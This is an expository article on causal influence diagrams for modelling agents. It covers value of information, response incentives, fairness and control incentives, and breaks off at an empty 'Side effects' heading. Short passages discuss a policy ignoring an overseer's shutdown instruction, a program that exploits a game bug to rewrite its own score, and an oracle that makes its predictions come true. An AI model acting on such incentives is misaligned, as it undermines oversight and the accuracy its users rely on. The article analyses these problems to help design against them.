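# Causal graphical models of agents: representing and discovering decisions, information and goals

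## Causal graphs, decisions and utilities

A causal influence diagram is a graph of causes and effects in which some variables stand for an agent's decisions and others for what the agent is trying to achieve. The agent may be an animal, a person, a firm or a piece of software. Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, use "agent" for any system that acts as if it were trying to steer the world in some direction.

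The diagrams help people work out which parts of a system make decisions, what information is available for each decision, and what goals the decisions serve. Knowing this makes it possible to predict much about the system before switching it on. For a program that recommends posts, one could predict whether its recommendations will depend on a reader's age, or whether changing a reader's opinions would further its goals.

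Both predictions are about what would happen if something were different. Recommendations depend on age if a different age would have led to different posts. The starting point is therefore a kind of model that can answer "what if" questions about any system, whether or not it contains an agent. Decisions are added to this model afterwards.

### Structural causal models and interventions

The usual choice is the structural causal model, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines it by four parts. The first is a set of variables that the modeller cares about. The second is a random input for each variable, which stands for everything the model leaves out. The third is a function for each variable, which computes its value from its random input and the values of its direct causes (its parents). The fourth is a probability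 distribution over the random inputs, which are independent of one another. No variable may cause itself, either directly or through other variables. All the randomness in the model comes from the inputs, so once their values are fixed, one can calculate every variable by applying the functions in order from causes to effects.

An arrow from each parent to its child gives the causal graph. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, borrow a small example from Pearl. A burglar can set off an alarm, a minor earthquake can set it off too, and when the alarm rings the security company calls. The graph has three arrows: burglar → alarm, earthquake → alarm, alarm → call. It records structure only. How common burglars are and how touchy the alarm is belong to the model, which adds numbers to the graph, and a great many models share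 this one graph. Averaging over the random inputs turns the functions into conditional probabilities, and the probability of any combination of outcomes is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(burglar, earthquake, alarm, call) = P(burglar) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglar, earthquake) × P(call | alarm)

An intervention changes a variable from outside. A hard intervention, written do(alarm = on), replaces the alarm's function with a constant, as when a technician presses the test button. The arrows into the alarm disappear and the arrow out of it stays, so the company still calls, but the ringing is no longer evidence of a burglar. Observing the alarm ring without intervening does make a burglar more likely. A soft intervention replaces the function with a new one that may still depend on other variables, as when the technician turns down the sensitivity or rewires the device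 to ignore tremors. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) also allows the new function to have parents that the old one lacked.

The difference between observing a variable and intervening on it matters to anyone choosing an action. *A Decision-Based View of Causality* (Heckerman and Shachter, 2013; first published in 1994) illustrates this with smoking. Suppose smokers get lung cancer more often than other people. If smoking causes the cancer, taking up smoking raises the risk. If instead a gene causes both the cancer and the desire to smoke, taking up smoking does not change the risk. Both explanations fit the same correlation, but only the first gives someone worried about cancer a reason not to smoke.

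All of this requires precisely defined variables. "Cardiovascular status" could mean blood pressure over a week or the amount of exercise that brings on chest pain, and those have different causes. Heckerman and Shachter recommend what decision analysts call the clarity test. A variable passes if a clairvoyant, who sees past, present and future, could give its value without asking what the modeller meant. For example, the average diameter of the patient's main coronary arteries, as an angiogram shows it a year from now, passes the test.

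### Reading information off the graph

A variable can carry information about another without causing it, which matters when working out what an agent would find useful to observe. The d-separation test checks whether one variable can still carry information about another once the values of a given set of other variables are known. It considers every path between the two variables, whichever way the arrows point. Three patterns can occur along a path.

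In a chain, such as burglar → alarm → call, a call is evidence of a burglar, but it adds nothing for someone who already knows whether the alarm rang. In a fork, such as smoking ← gene → cancer, smoking and cancer are correlated, but smoking doesn't help predict cancer once the gene is known. In a collider, such as burglar → alarm ← earthquake, burglars and earthquakes are independent until someone learns that the alarm rang. After that, learning of an earthquake makes a burglar less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. Learning only of the company's call has the same effect, because the call is a consequence of the alarm.

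A set Z blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z, or a collider whose middle variable and its descendants are all outside Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every model with that graph. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z in at least one model with that graph, though they may still be independent in a particular model because the numbers happen to cancel. Most graphical results about agents likewise either rule out a property in every model with a given graph or show only that at least one such model has it.

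### Adding decisions, utilities and observations

A causal influence diagram divides the variables of a causal graph into three groups. Chance nodes are ordinary variables like those above. Decision nodes are variables whose values the agent chooses. Utility nodes have real-number values, and the agent aims to maximize their sum. Modellers commonly draw the three types as circles, squares and diamonds, respectively. Everitt and colleagues forbid arrows out of utility nodes in their 2021 paper, but the 2019 paper allowed them because the ban makes some repeated decision problems awkward to draw.

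The underlying model has a function for every variable except the decisions. For each decision, the agent chooses a decision rule, which is a function from the values of the decision's parents to an action. The rule also takes a random input, so the agent can randomize its choice. The agent's decision rules together make up its policy. If there is only one decision, the rule and the policy are the same.

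Arrows into decisions have a different meaning from other arrows because a decision has no function until the agent chooses one. In an example from the 2019 paper, a machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake to make its user fit. Physical activity and calorie intake both affect fitness. The system cannot observe activity, but it gets a step count from a fitness tracker, and activity affects the step count. The arrow from activity to fitness means that the function for fitness takes activity as an argument. The arrow from step count to calorie intake means that the function the system chooses for calorie intake may take step count as an argument. In general, an arrow into a decision, called an information link, means that the agent observes the variable before deciding, while every other arrow means that one variable directly causes another.

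An information link assumes little, because the agent may ignore what it observes. Omitting a link is a stronger assumption. Since there is no arrow from activity to calorie intake, no policy available to the system can respond to activity except through the step count. Modellers can also add or delete an information link without changing any function in the model, which makes it easy to compare how well the agent could do with and without it.

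Once the agent has chosen a policy, its decision rule goes into the empty slot. Every variable now has a function, and the result is an ordinary structural causal model in which interventions and d-separation work as before. The information links have become causal arrows like the rest, at least where the rule makes use of them. The expected utility of a policy π is the average of total utility U in the model that π completes,

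EU(π) = Σ u × P(U = u | π), summed over the possible values u,

and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. Everitt and colleagues link the two kinds of graph to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between a physical stance, which explains a system by its workings, and an intentional stance, which explains it by its aims. A causal graph suits the physical stance and an influence diagram the intentional one.

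Requiring the remaining arrows to be causal is stricter than what ordinary influence diagrams require, since their arrows into chance nodes represent probabilistic dependence. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate the difference with a bet on a fair coin. The gambler calls heads or tails and wins if the coin matches the call. If the modeller leaves the coin out of the diagram, the chance of winning is one half whatever the call, so an ordinary influence diagram needs no arrow from the call to the win. But the call does affect the outcome, because on any given toss a different call would have reversed the result. An ordinary influence diagram may also need arrows that suggest effects the modeller does not believe exist. If the modeller leaves out a gene that affects several aspects of health, the diagram may need arrows that suggest smoking affects the heart, even though the modeller assumes that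 diet does and smoking does not.

Their remedy, which they named the causal influence diagram, requires that once a node's parents have their values, no choice among the available decisions can change the node further. This condition covers only the effects of the agent's own decisions. The later work on AI systems also requires arrows between any two non-decision variables to be causal, because it involves questions about changes the agent did not make, such as whether an admissions program would grade an applicant differently had the applicant's race been different.

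### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares in a row and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The mouse gets a utility of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise.

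The diagram has a decision node D (the direction chosen), a chance node X (the position reached) and a utility node U, with the arrows D → X → U. The cheese's location has no node because it is part of the random input to U, just as slipping is part of the random input to X. No arrow enters D, so the mouse observes nothing before it moves, and its policy can only be a fixed direction or a random choice between the two.

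Four things can happen on the ice:

| Mouse slips | Cheese | Probability | If it chose right | If it chose left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Right | 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 | Finds it | Misses |
| No | Left | 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075 | Misses | Finds it |
| Yes | Right | 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 | Misses | Finds it |
| Yes | Left | 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 | Finds it | Misses |

The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30 if it chooses left. Utility is 1 or 0, so these are also the expected utilities. A mouse that chooses right with probability r has expected utility 0.30 + 0.40r, which is largest at r = 1, so choosing at random only lowers its expected utility. If p is the probability that the mouse ends up where it chose to go, and q is the probability that the cheese is on the right, then the advantage of right over left is (2p − 1)(2q − 1),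 which here is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

When the policy "always go right" is assigned to D, the diagram becomes an ordinary causal model. If somebody then picks up the mouse and sets it down on the left, do(X = left), its expected utility falls to 0.10. The choice at D is still "right", but it no longer affects the outcome. This is consistent with d-separation. Because D → X → U is a chain, the chance of cheese for an onlooker who knows that the mouse is on the right is 0.9, whichever way the mouse had meant to go.

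As an example of a soft intervention, suppose someone treats the ice so that the mouse lands where it chose only a quarter of the time. Going right then yields 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. A mouse that knew about the treatment would do better to go left, but the mouse in the completed model still goes right because its policy is a fixed function. To represent a mouse that learns about the treatment before choosing and changes its policy, the model needs extra variables for the rules themselves, called mechanism variables.

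Structural models can also answer counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened in a case whose outcome is already known. Suppose the mouse went right and found the cheese. Would it have found it by going left? Hammond and colleagues describe Pearl's method for answering this in three steps. The first is to update the probabilities of the random inputs given what happened. Only the top and bottom rows of the table fit, and their updated probabilities are 0.675/0.70, about 0.96, and 0.025/0.70, about 0.04. The second step is to intervene to set D to left. The third is to work out the result. The mouse misses the cheese in both rows, so it would certainly have missed it by going left, although a mouse we know nothing about finds it there three times in ten. The result is certain because the functions assume that a mouse that slipped after choosing right would also have slipped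 after choosing left. A table of success rates for the two directions would not include that assumption, which is why counterfactual questions need the full structural model.

### From decision analysis to AI safety

Ronald Howard and James Matheson devised influence diagrams in the 1970s to help people make hard decisions. Their *Influence Diagram Retrospective* dates the invention to the middle of that decade, while the *Comment on Influence Diagram Retrospective*, by someone who took part, reports a first use in 1973. Analysts were then modelling political conflicts in the Persian Gulf to estimate the value of the information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency gathered. The older tool, the decision tree, has a branch for every outcome of every choice and chance event, and the region had too many possible scenarios to draw. An influence diagram needs one node per variable, and the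 analysts found that policy makers could follow it. Horvitz (2005) recounts in *From the Guest Editor* that the founding manuscript remained a hard-to-find technical report from 1981 until the journal *Decision Analysis* printed it in 2005.

Computer scientists were slow to adopt influence diagrams. In *Influence Diagrams*, Pearl says this was because the original version had no formal account of, for example, which independencies a graph encodes and how to compute with it efficiently. Bayesian networks, which contain only chance variables, had such an account from the start and became the centre of research on graphical models.

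The first of two later developments that matter for the study of agents was the extension of influence diagrams to several decision-makers. Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, gave each agent its own decision and utility nodes. In their example, Alice is thinking of building a patio and of poisoning a tree in Bob's garden that would block its ocean view. Bob can see whether the tree is sick, but not whether Alice poisoned it, and can pay for a tree doctor. Alice sees whether a doctor came, but not how the tree is doing, before she decides whether to build the patio. Information links in the diagram show what each of them knows when making a decision. Koller and Milch mainly wanted to save computation. If *n* landowners build one after another along a road, each seeing only what stands immediately to the north, the diagram grows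 linearly with *n*, while the corresponding game tree grows exponentially.

The other development was to read influence diagrams causally. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defined cause and effect relative to a set of decisions, and showed that influence diagrams in "canonical form" can answer counterfactual questions, which ordinary ones cannot. In 2002 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed the combination that current work uses, in which every node except the decisions has a function. His later *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014) treats causal claims as claims about how different regimes relate, chiefly observation and intervention, and connects influence diagrams with Pearl's graphs. Hammond and colleagues brought the two developments together in causal games, which, like Koller and Milch's diagrams, have several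 agents, and whose arrows support interventions and counterfactuals.

The use of these diagrams in AI safety dates from 2019, when Everitt and colleagues published the paper with the fitness tracker example. Howard and Matheson had drawn diagrams to help a decision-maker choose well. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that training will produce a system that chooses well by its own objective, and they use the diagram to predict what such a system would have an incentive to observe and to influence.

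### Who labels the nodes

In decision analysis, people rarely dispute which variables are decisions and which are utilities, because the decision-maker is the client, who can state the options and the desired outcomes. Modellers can't get this information from a trained AI system in the same way. The system may have several components, each trained towards a different target, and it may be far from obvious whether the decision-maker is one component, all of them together or the training process. Kenton and colleagues observe that modellers often assume the causal model without much justification, and that a mistake at this stage can carry over into the safety analysis.

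The mouse example shows that observation alone cannot establish which variables are decisions and which are utilities. On the same ice, with the same cheese, a clockwork toy that always rolls right would reach the cheese 70 times in a hundred, and every probability an observer could estimate would match that for a mouse following its best policy. Yet a square around D and a diamond around U would be wrong for the toy, because it would keep rolling right even if the cheese moved permanently to the left. The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the model contains only choice and position, position becomes the utility, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake.

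So a diagram's labels are claims about how a system would behave in circumstances that may never have arisen, and in principle they could be tested by experiments. Until someone runs those experiments, any conclusion from the diagram about what an agent would like to know or control is only as reliable as the modeller's guess about where the agent is.

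## What an agent needs to know before it decides

If the squares in a diagram mark an agent's real decisions and the diamonds mark what it is really trying to achieve, the diagram helps to work out which information would be useful to the agent before it decides. Designers care about this because a well-trained system will tend to use whatever information improves its score. If the system cannot observe a useful fact, it may infer that fact from what it can observe.

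### The value of an observation

Ronald Howard introduced the standard measure, the value of information, in 1966. It compares the best the agent can do in two versions of a model, one with an information link from a variable X to the decision D and one without it:

value of X for D = max EU(π) with the link X → D − max EU(π) without it

X must not be a descendant of D, because a link from X to D would then create a cycle. For a lone agent, the value of observing X is never negative, because the agent can always ignore what it sees. With several agents the value can be negative, because, as Everitt, Fox and colleagues point out, an adversary who knows the agent is better informed may play more cautiously.

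In the mouse's original diagram, random inputs accounted for the cheese's location and the slipping. To work out how much knowing them would help the mouse, we give each its own node, C for the side the cheese is on and S for whether the mouse will slip. The arrows are now D → X ← S and X → U ← C.

| The mouse observes | Best policy | Expected utility | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Go right | 0.70 | – |
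| The cheese | Go towards the cheese | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Whether it will slip | Go right, or left if it will slip | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Both | Go towards the cheese, or away from it if it will slip | 1.00 | 0.30 |

A mouse that sees the cheese fails only when it slips, a quarter of the time. If it instead knows in advance whether it will slip, it can always end up on the right, and fails only when the cheese is on the left. These two gains do not add up to the gain from knowing both, because seeing the cheese is worth 0.05 to a mouse that knows nothing else but 0.10 to one that already knows whether it will slip.

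### The graphical criterion

Modellers often know a diagram's arrows but not its probabilities or utility functions, and the arrows alone can show that some observations have no value. In a diagram with one decision D, observing a variable X can have positive value only if X is d-connected to some utility node downstream of D, given D and the agent's other observations. Other utility nodes do not matter because D cannot affect them. The test conditions on the other observations because X is useful only if it adds information they do not provide.

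Both new nodes in the mouse diagram pass the test, through the paths C → U and S → X → U. In the fitness tracker example from the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, an estimate of walking distance fails. The agent observes both the step count and this estimate, which is computed from the step count alone. The estimate is correlated with fitness, but every path from it to fitness runs through the step count or the decision. The agent knows both, so the estimate doesn't help it decide.

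The criterion is sound, meaning that an observation that fails it is worthless in every model with that graph. An agent with any optimal policy could act as if the failing observation always had the same value, chosen from those it can actually take. Given the action and the other observations, the real value carries no information about any utility the agent can affect, so the modified policy does just as well without the link from that observation to the decision.

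The test is also complete, meaning that for any X that passes, some model with that graph makes X valuable. The proof constructs such a model. In the simplest case, a fair coin sits at the source of the path joining X to the utility, and the variables on the path copy its result towards both X and the utility. The utility is 1 if the action matches the coin and 0 otherwise. An agent that sees X always scores 1, while one that does not scores 0.5 on average.

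If the path contains colliders, the proof uses a kind of encryption. Suppose the path is X → W ← Q → U and the agent already observes W. Let X and Q be independent fair bits, let W be 1 exactly when they differ, and let the agent score 1 for matching Q. Neither X nor W alone gives any information about Q, but together they determine it. X can therefore be valuable, even though it has no effect on the utility and is independent of it, because it lets the agent decode W.

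Completeness guarantees only that X is valuable for some numbers, which may not be the actual ones. Suppose the mouse cannot see the cheese but smells it on the left or the right, and the smell comes from the correct side 80 percent of the time. The smell satisfies the criterion, but even when it comes from the left, the chance that the cheese is on the right is (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or about 0.69. The mouse should therefore go right regardless, so the smell has no value even though it is informative. If the smell is correct 95 percent of the time, the mouse should follow it, which raises expected utility from 0.70 to 0.725.

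An earlier attempt at a completeness proof failed because it overlooked this difference between information and useful information, assuming that X must have value if the utility depends on it. In 2021, Everitt and colleagues published what they believe is the first correct proof. The 2019 paper had acknowledged that graphs can overestimate incentives, but suggested that almost all choices of numbers would probably produce any incentive a graph permits. The mouse example is evidence against that suggestion, because the smell is useless at every accuracy from 10 to 90 percent.

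The arrows alone also don't show how large the value is. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) study decision trees with unknown payoffs and ask by what factor extra information could raise the expected payoff if the payoffs could be any non-negative numbers. For a buyer offered a used car that is equally likely to be good or bad, the largest possible factor is 2. Deciding after an inspection cannot earn more than the sum of what always buying and always declining would earn, and the better of those two earns at least half that sum. The same bound applies to the mouse because it also has two actions.

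### Responding to what the agent never sees

A mouse that follows an accurate smell also responds to the cheese. If somebody moves the cheese to the other side, the smell usually moves too and the mouse changes direction, even though it has never seen the cheese. A policy responds to a variable X in this sense if some intervention do(X = x) would change the decision for at least one setting of the random inputs. X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. The agent chooses its policy before the intervention, so the decision changes only because the policy receives different inputs.

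The word "every" excludes responses that don't help the agent. If the ice is so slippery that the mouse lands on either side at random, following the smell and ignoring it are both optimal, so the cheese has no response incentive.

A variable can have value of information without a response incentive, or a response incentive without value of information. Knowing in advance whether it will slip would help the mouse a lot, but nothing the mouse observes depends on whether it will slip, so it cannot respond. If a keeper chooses where to put the cheese and the mouse can see the cheese, the mouse responds to the keeper's choice but would gain nothing from being told about it, because it already sees where the cheese is.

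Deleting the information link from every observation that fails the value-of-information criterion gives the reduced graph. A diagram with one decision, D, permits a response incentive on X exactly when the reduced graph has a directed path from X to D. If there is no such path, X cannot affect D under an optimal policy that uses only the remaining links, and such a policy always exists.

The method can delete several links at once without removing information the agent needs, because the choice of links depends on the graph's arrows and not on the probabilities. Suppose the mouse had two noses that always agreed. Each would add nothing given the other, but losing both could leave the mouse worse off. The method keeps both links because each nose has a path to the utility through the cheese that the other nose does not block.

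Whether a response incentive is desirable depends on the variable. A designer wants an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, but usually doesn't want it to respond to a person's race or gender. Carey, Lee and Evans (2024) note in *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* that if an overseer's instruction cannot reach the system through any observation that has value, some optimal policy ignores the instruction.

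### Predicting students' grades

In a 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. They assume that race affects which high school a student attends, that the school affects the quality of the student's education, and that this quality affects the university grade. They also assume that gender affects none of these. The program observes high school and gender, and its utility is the accuracy of its prediction.

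Gender is d-separated from accuracy given the high school and the predicted grade, so the reduced graph omits the link from gender to the predicted grade. It keeps the link from high school, and therefore contains the path race → high school → predicted grade. As a result, there can be a response incentive on race but not on gender.

Suppose graduates of school A average a grade of 70 at university, graduates of school B average 60, and the program does best by predicting the average for each applicant's school. Consider an applicant from A who would have gone to B had their race been different. The program predicts 70 for this applicant, but would have predicted 60 had their race been different. Yet the program never observes race, and knowing race would not improve its prediction, because race adds no information about the grade once the school is known.

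This is a violation of counterfactual fairness, a standard that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017. A policy meets the standard if, for a person with attribute a about whom the program has observed o,

P(D would have been d had the attribute been a′ | o, a) = P(D = d | o, a)

for every decision d and every alternative attribute a′. Kusner and colleagues showed that a violation is possible only if the attribute is an ancestor of the decision. In the example both race and gender are ancestors, so a badly designed program could violate the standard for either. The response incentive identifies the attributes for which good performance requires a violation. Everitt and colleagues proved that in a model with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if that attribute has a response incentive.

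One suggested fix is to remove the program's access to the student's high school. This eliminates the response incentive on race but makes the predictions less accurate, because gender, the only remaining input, does not predict grades. Race now has value of information, however, because nothing the program observes blocks the path from race through school to grade. If the designers later add an input that correlates with race, the program will have an incentive to use it. Checking which variables have value of information can reveal this risk before anyone adds the input.

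Critics of counterfactual fairness say that it is too strict, because an attribute may affect a decision through a variable that is reasonable to use. One reply is to label each causal path as fair or unfair. In their 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues propose looking instead at what the decision-maker wants to know. Their example is based on graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. In the example, two hypothetical universities both take department choice into account, one to fill each department with the right number of students and the other to keep women out. The causal path from gender to admission is the same in both, but only the second university would benefit from knowing an applicant's gender.

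*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) combines the two tests, so that a design has an incentive for unfairness only if a protected attribute has both a response incentive and value of information. The grade predictor has no such incentive under this test, and neither does the paper's own example, a program that estimates the risk of car accidents from marital status and home address. In that example, race affects where people live, and address affects how many accidents get recorded but not how many happen. Clearing this program seems too lenient, since it would assign some people a higher risk because of where they live even though they drive no worse. The combined test checks whether a system is trying to find out someone's race, but people can be disadvantaged because of race even when no system is trying to find it out.

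### When there are several decisions

When an agent makes more than one decision, an observation may be useful only because the agent can pass it on to a later decision. Suppose the mouse starts on a ledge from which it can see the cheese, and can scratch either the left wall or the right wall. It then drops to the middle square, where it can see the scratch but not the cheese, and has forgotten what it saw. Scratching affects neither the ice nor the cheese, but seeing the cheese from the ledge is still worth 0.05 because the mouse can use the scratch to mark which way to go.

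Whether a link is useful can also depend on other links. If the mouse can still see the cheese from the middle square, it learns nothing new from the scratch, and the link from scratch to direction fails the criterion. Once a modeller deletes that link, scratching no longer affects any utility, so the link from the cheese to the scratching decision, which passed before the deletion, now fails too. With several decisions, the modeller has to keep testing and deleting links until none fail. The order of deletion does not affect the final graph.

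Steffen Lauritzen and Dennis Nilsson had shown that the agent can do just as well after these deletions if the graph is soluble. A graph is soluble if the decisions can be put in an order such that the agent can choose the best rule for each one without knowing which rules it used earlier. The version in which the mouse forgets the cheese is not soluble. A scratch on the left might mean the cheese is on the left or on the right, depending on the rule the mouse followed on the ledge, so the mouse has to know that rule to interpret the scratch. A graph is soluble whenever the agent remembers all its earlier observations and actions, and in some cases where it forgets.

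Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the converse, that if a link from a chance node to a decision remains after all the deletions in a soluble graph, the observation is valuable in some model with that graph. This was the first complete criterion for graphs with several decisions.

The proof is harder with several decisions than with one because a later decision can make an earlier observation unnecessary. Suppose the agent scores a point if its final action matches a coin. If it sees the coin before that action, it doesn't need to see it earlier. The proof makes the earlier observation matter by using what is essentially a game with two envelopes, each containing a random bit. The agent first opens one envelope. It then sees the coin, names an envelope and states the bit inside. It earns one point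 for a correct bit and another for naming the envelope that corresponds to the coin. An agent that sees the coin before opening an envelope always earns 2 points. Otherwise it opens the wrong envelope half the time and has to guess the bit in the other, so it averages 1.75 points.

In larger graphs, each decision that must pass information along needs a similar reward of its own, and these rewards may depend on further decisions. Van Merwijk and colleagues arrange them in a tree. They copy variables that appear in more than one place, so that the rewards do not interfere, and then solve the decisions from last to first. The result applies, for example, to an AI system that receives a suggested action from a person at each step. Under the criterion, observing these suggestions can have value, since they may reveal what the system's reward depends on.

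The theorem does not cover the value of remembering one's own past decisions. If an agent makes two choices that jointly determine its utility and there is no uncertainty, the deletions do not remove the link from the first choice to the second. But the agent can decide on a good pair of choices in advance, so it does not need to observe the first one.

For graphs that are not soluble, Sanghack Lee and Elias Bareinboim proposed a stronger test in 2020, but as of 2024 nobody had shown whether it is complete. Carey and colleagues proved that one of the test's conditions is necessary for a wide class of graphs, including one with the same structure as the forgetful mouse's. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives a complete criterion for response incentives only for single decisions.

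A modeller can sometimes avoid the difficulty by treating the whole policy as one decision, but this obscures at which step the agent needs the information. The modeller can also hold all the other decision rules fixed, but this gives wrong answers if the agent would change them after learning something new. Both shortcuts also hide redundant actions and observations. In an example from *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent can set two variables, and there are 15 combinations of what to set and what to observe. An agent that uses everything available wastes effort on an action and an observation that never improve the best achievable reward.

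The potential value of information is also harder to calculate when an agent makes many decisions. Berker and colleagues show that, for an agent that remembers everything it has seen and done, deciding whether full information could multiply its payoff by a given factor is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method. For an agent that forgets, deciding whether perfect memory could multiply its payoff by a given factor belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still.

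## What an agent has reason to influence

The mouse would be better off if the cheese were certain to be on the right, but it can't move the cheese. It can change its own position, and does so to reach the cheese. If there is frost on the ice, it will also leave tracks, which don't affect its chances of getting the cheese. So an agent may want to control a variable it can't affect, change a variable to further its goal, or change one only as a side effect. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, likewise separates what an agent wants to control from how it will influence its environment.

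### The value of control

Like the value of information, the value of control compares the best an agent can do in two situations. In one, it chooses only its policy π. In the other, it also chooses a new function g for some variable X other than the decision:

value of control of X = max EU(π, g) − max EU(π)

The new function may use only X's existing parents and random input, so this is a soft intervention. Everitt and colleagues quote Shachter and Heckerman, who describe the value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain variable optimally.

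If the mouse could control its position directly, it would always end up on the right and find the cheese with probability 0.90 instead of 0.70, so control of its position is worth 0.20. Control of the cheese's location is worth 0.05, because a mouse that could keep the cheese on the right would fail only when it slipped.

Control can also be valuable because it improves the agent's information. A smell that is correct 80 percent of the time is worthless to the mouse. But if the mouse could choose the function that determines the smell, it would make the smell always match the cheese. It would then do as well as a mouse that sees the cheese, with an expected utility of 0.75, so controlling the smell is worth 0.05. A hard intervention that fixed the smell on one side would be worth nothing, so a definition that allowed only hard interventions would miss this kind of value.

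A variable may be worth observing but not controlling, or the reverse. In the fitness tracker example, dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so the system would benefit from observing them, but dirtying them in some other way would not improve anyone's fitness. A more skilled designer would have built a better tracker, so the designer's skill has value of control, but the system gains nothing by learning how skilled the designer was if it already knows exactly how the tracker's firmware works.

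Shachter observed in 1986 that only ancestors of a utility node can have value of control. Everitt and colleagues gave an exact condition for diagrams with one decision. Such a diagram permits a positive value of control for X if and only if the reduced graph has a directed path from X to a utility node. The estimate of walking distance therefore cannot have positive value of control, because the reduced graph omits the useless link from it to the decision.

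The path from X to the utility is necessary because, if the reduced graph has none, some optimal policy uses only the remaining information links whatever new function X gets, and under that policy X has no effect on utility. The agent would do just as well by following the same policy without the new function. A path is also enough for some model to have the property. If the path avoids the decision, let X normally be 0 and let every later variable on the path copy the one before it. Setting X to 1 then raises the utility from 0 to 1. If the path runs through the decision, the proof reuses the coin-matching task from the value-of-information proof, with X as a switch on the signal that shows the agent how the coin landed. The switch is normally off, and an agent that controls X can turn it on.

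### Why the value of control overstates incentives

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an agent as having an "intervention incentive" on any variable with a positive value of control. Carey and colleagues objected that this overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. By this definition, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though it may have no move that would do so.

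The value of control can shrink as an agent's real control grows. Let p again be the probability that the mouse lands where it chose to go, and suppose p is at least one half. A mouse that goes right has expected utility 0.1 + 0.8p, so control of its position is worth 0.8(1 − p). This is 0.40 when the ice makes the mouse's choice irrelevant (p = 0.5). It is zero on a dry floor (p = 1), where the mouse already has all the control it could use, even though that is where it can best use its position to get the cheese.

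The value of control is still useful to designers who don't fully trust their diagram, because they may have overlooked a way for the agent to reach a variable. Someone has made a Super Mario game run arbitrary code by pressing buttons in the right order, and a program that learned to do this might rewrite its own score. A variable with a high value of control deserves protection even if the diagram shows no way for the agent to reach it.

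### Influence as a means

Telling whether an agent uses X as a means requires isolating the part of its decision's effect that passes through X. Let d be an alternative to the agent's actual decision, and let X_d be the value X would have had under d, given the same random inputs. Then U_{X_d} is the total utility that would result if X were set to X_d while the agent still made its actual decision. Researchers call this a nested counterfactual because the value of X in one counterfactual becomes the intervention in another.

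X has an instrumental control incentive if, for every optimal policy, there are observations o and an alternative decision d such that

E[U_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Carey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online and wants the students to do well in a test. The decision affects the results both directly and through attendance. To add some numbers, suppose 80 percent of students attend if the lecture is not online and 60 percent if it is. The average result is 40 points, plus half a point for each percentage point of attendance, plus 5 points if students can watch the lecture again online.

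| Lecture | Attendance | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Not online | 80% | 80 |
| Online | 60% | 75 |
| Not online, with attendance as if it were online | 60% | 70 |

The lecturer's best choice is to keep the lecture offline. The nested counterfactual in the bottom row gives 70 points instead of the actual 80, so attendance has an instrumental control incentive. Attendance also determines the lecturer's choice here. If it stayed at 80 percent whether the lecture was online or offline, the lecturer would put the lecture online and the average would be 85.

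Student illness lowers attendance too, and the lecturer would prevent it if they could. But putting a lecture online doesn't affect who is ill, so illness has no instrumental control incentive. The number of graduate students in the class also affects attendance, and the lecturer can't control it either. If the lecturer knows this number, it can have a response incentive, since the best decision may depend on it.

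A diagram with one decision D permits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from D through X to a utility node. This graphical criterion does not require deleting any information links first, because a directed path that leaves D cannot return to it without creating a cycle.

If no directed path runs from D through X to a utility node, then either D cannot affect X or X cannot affect utility. In the first case, X_d, the value X would take under decision d, always equals X, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. In the second, the replacement may change X but not utility. For the converse, take a path from D through X to a utility node. Let D be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. The only optimal decision is 1, which yields a utility of 1. Giving X the value it would have had under decision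 0 makes every later variable on the path 0, including utility.

Removing either half of the path removes the incentive. Everitt and colleagues apply this reasoning to a program that answers questions and earns a reward when its answers prove correct. A prediction that a company will go bankrupt may scare off investors and so come true, which gives the program a reason to influence the world through its answers. Stuart Armstrong proposed tossing a coin after each question. If it lands heads, people read the answer, but the reward is zero. If it lands tails, nobody reads the answer, and the program earns a reward if the answer matches what later happens. The program's answers can therefore affect the world only when its reward is fixed at zero.

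### Side effects

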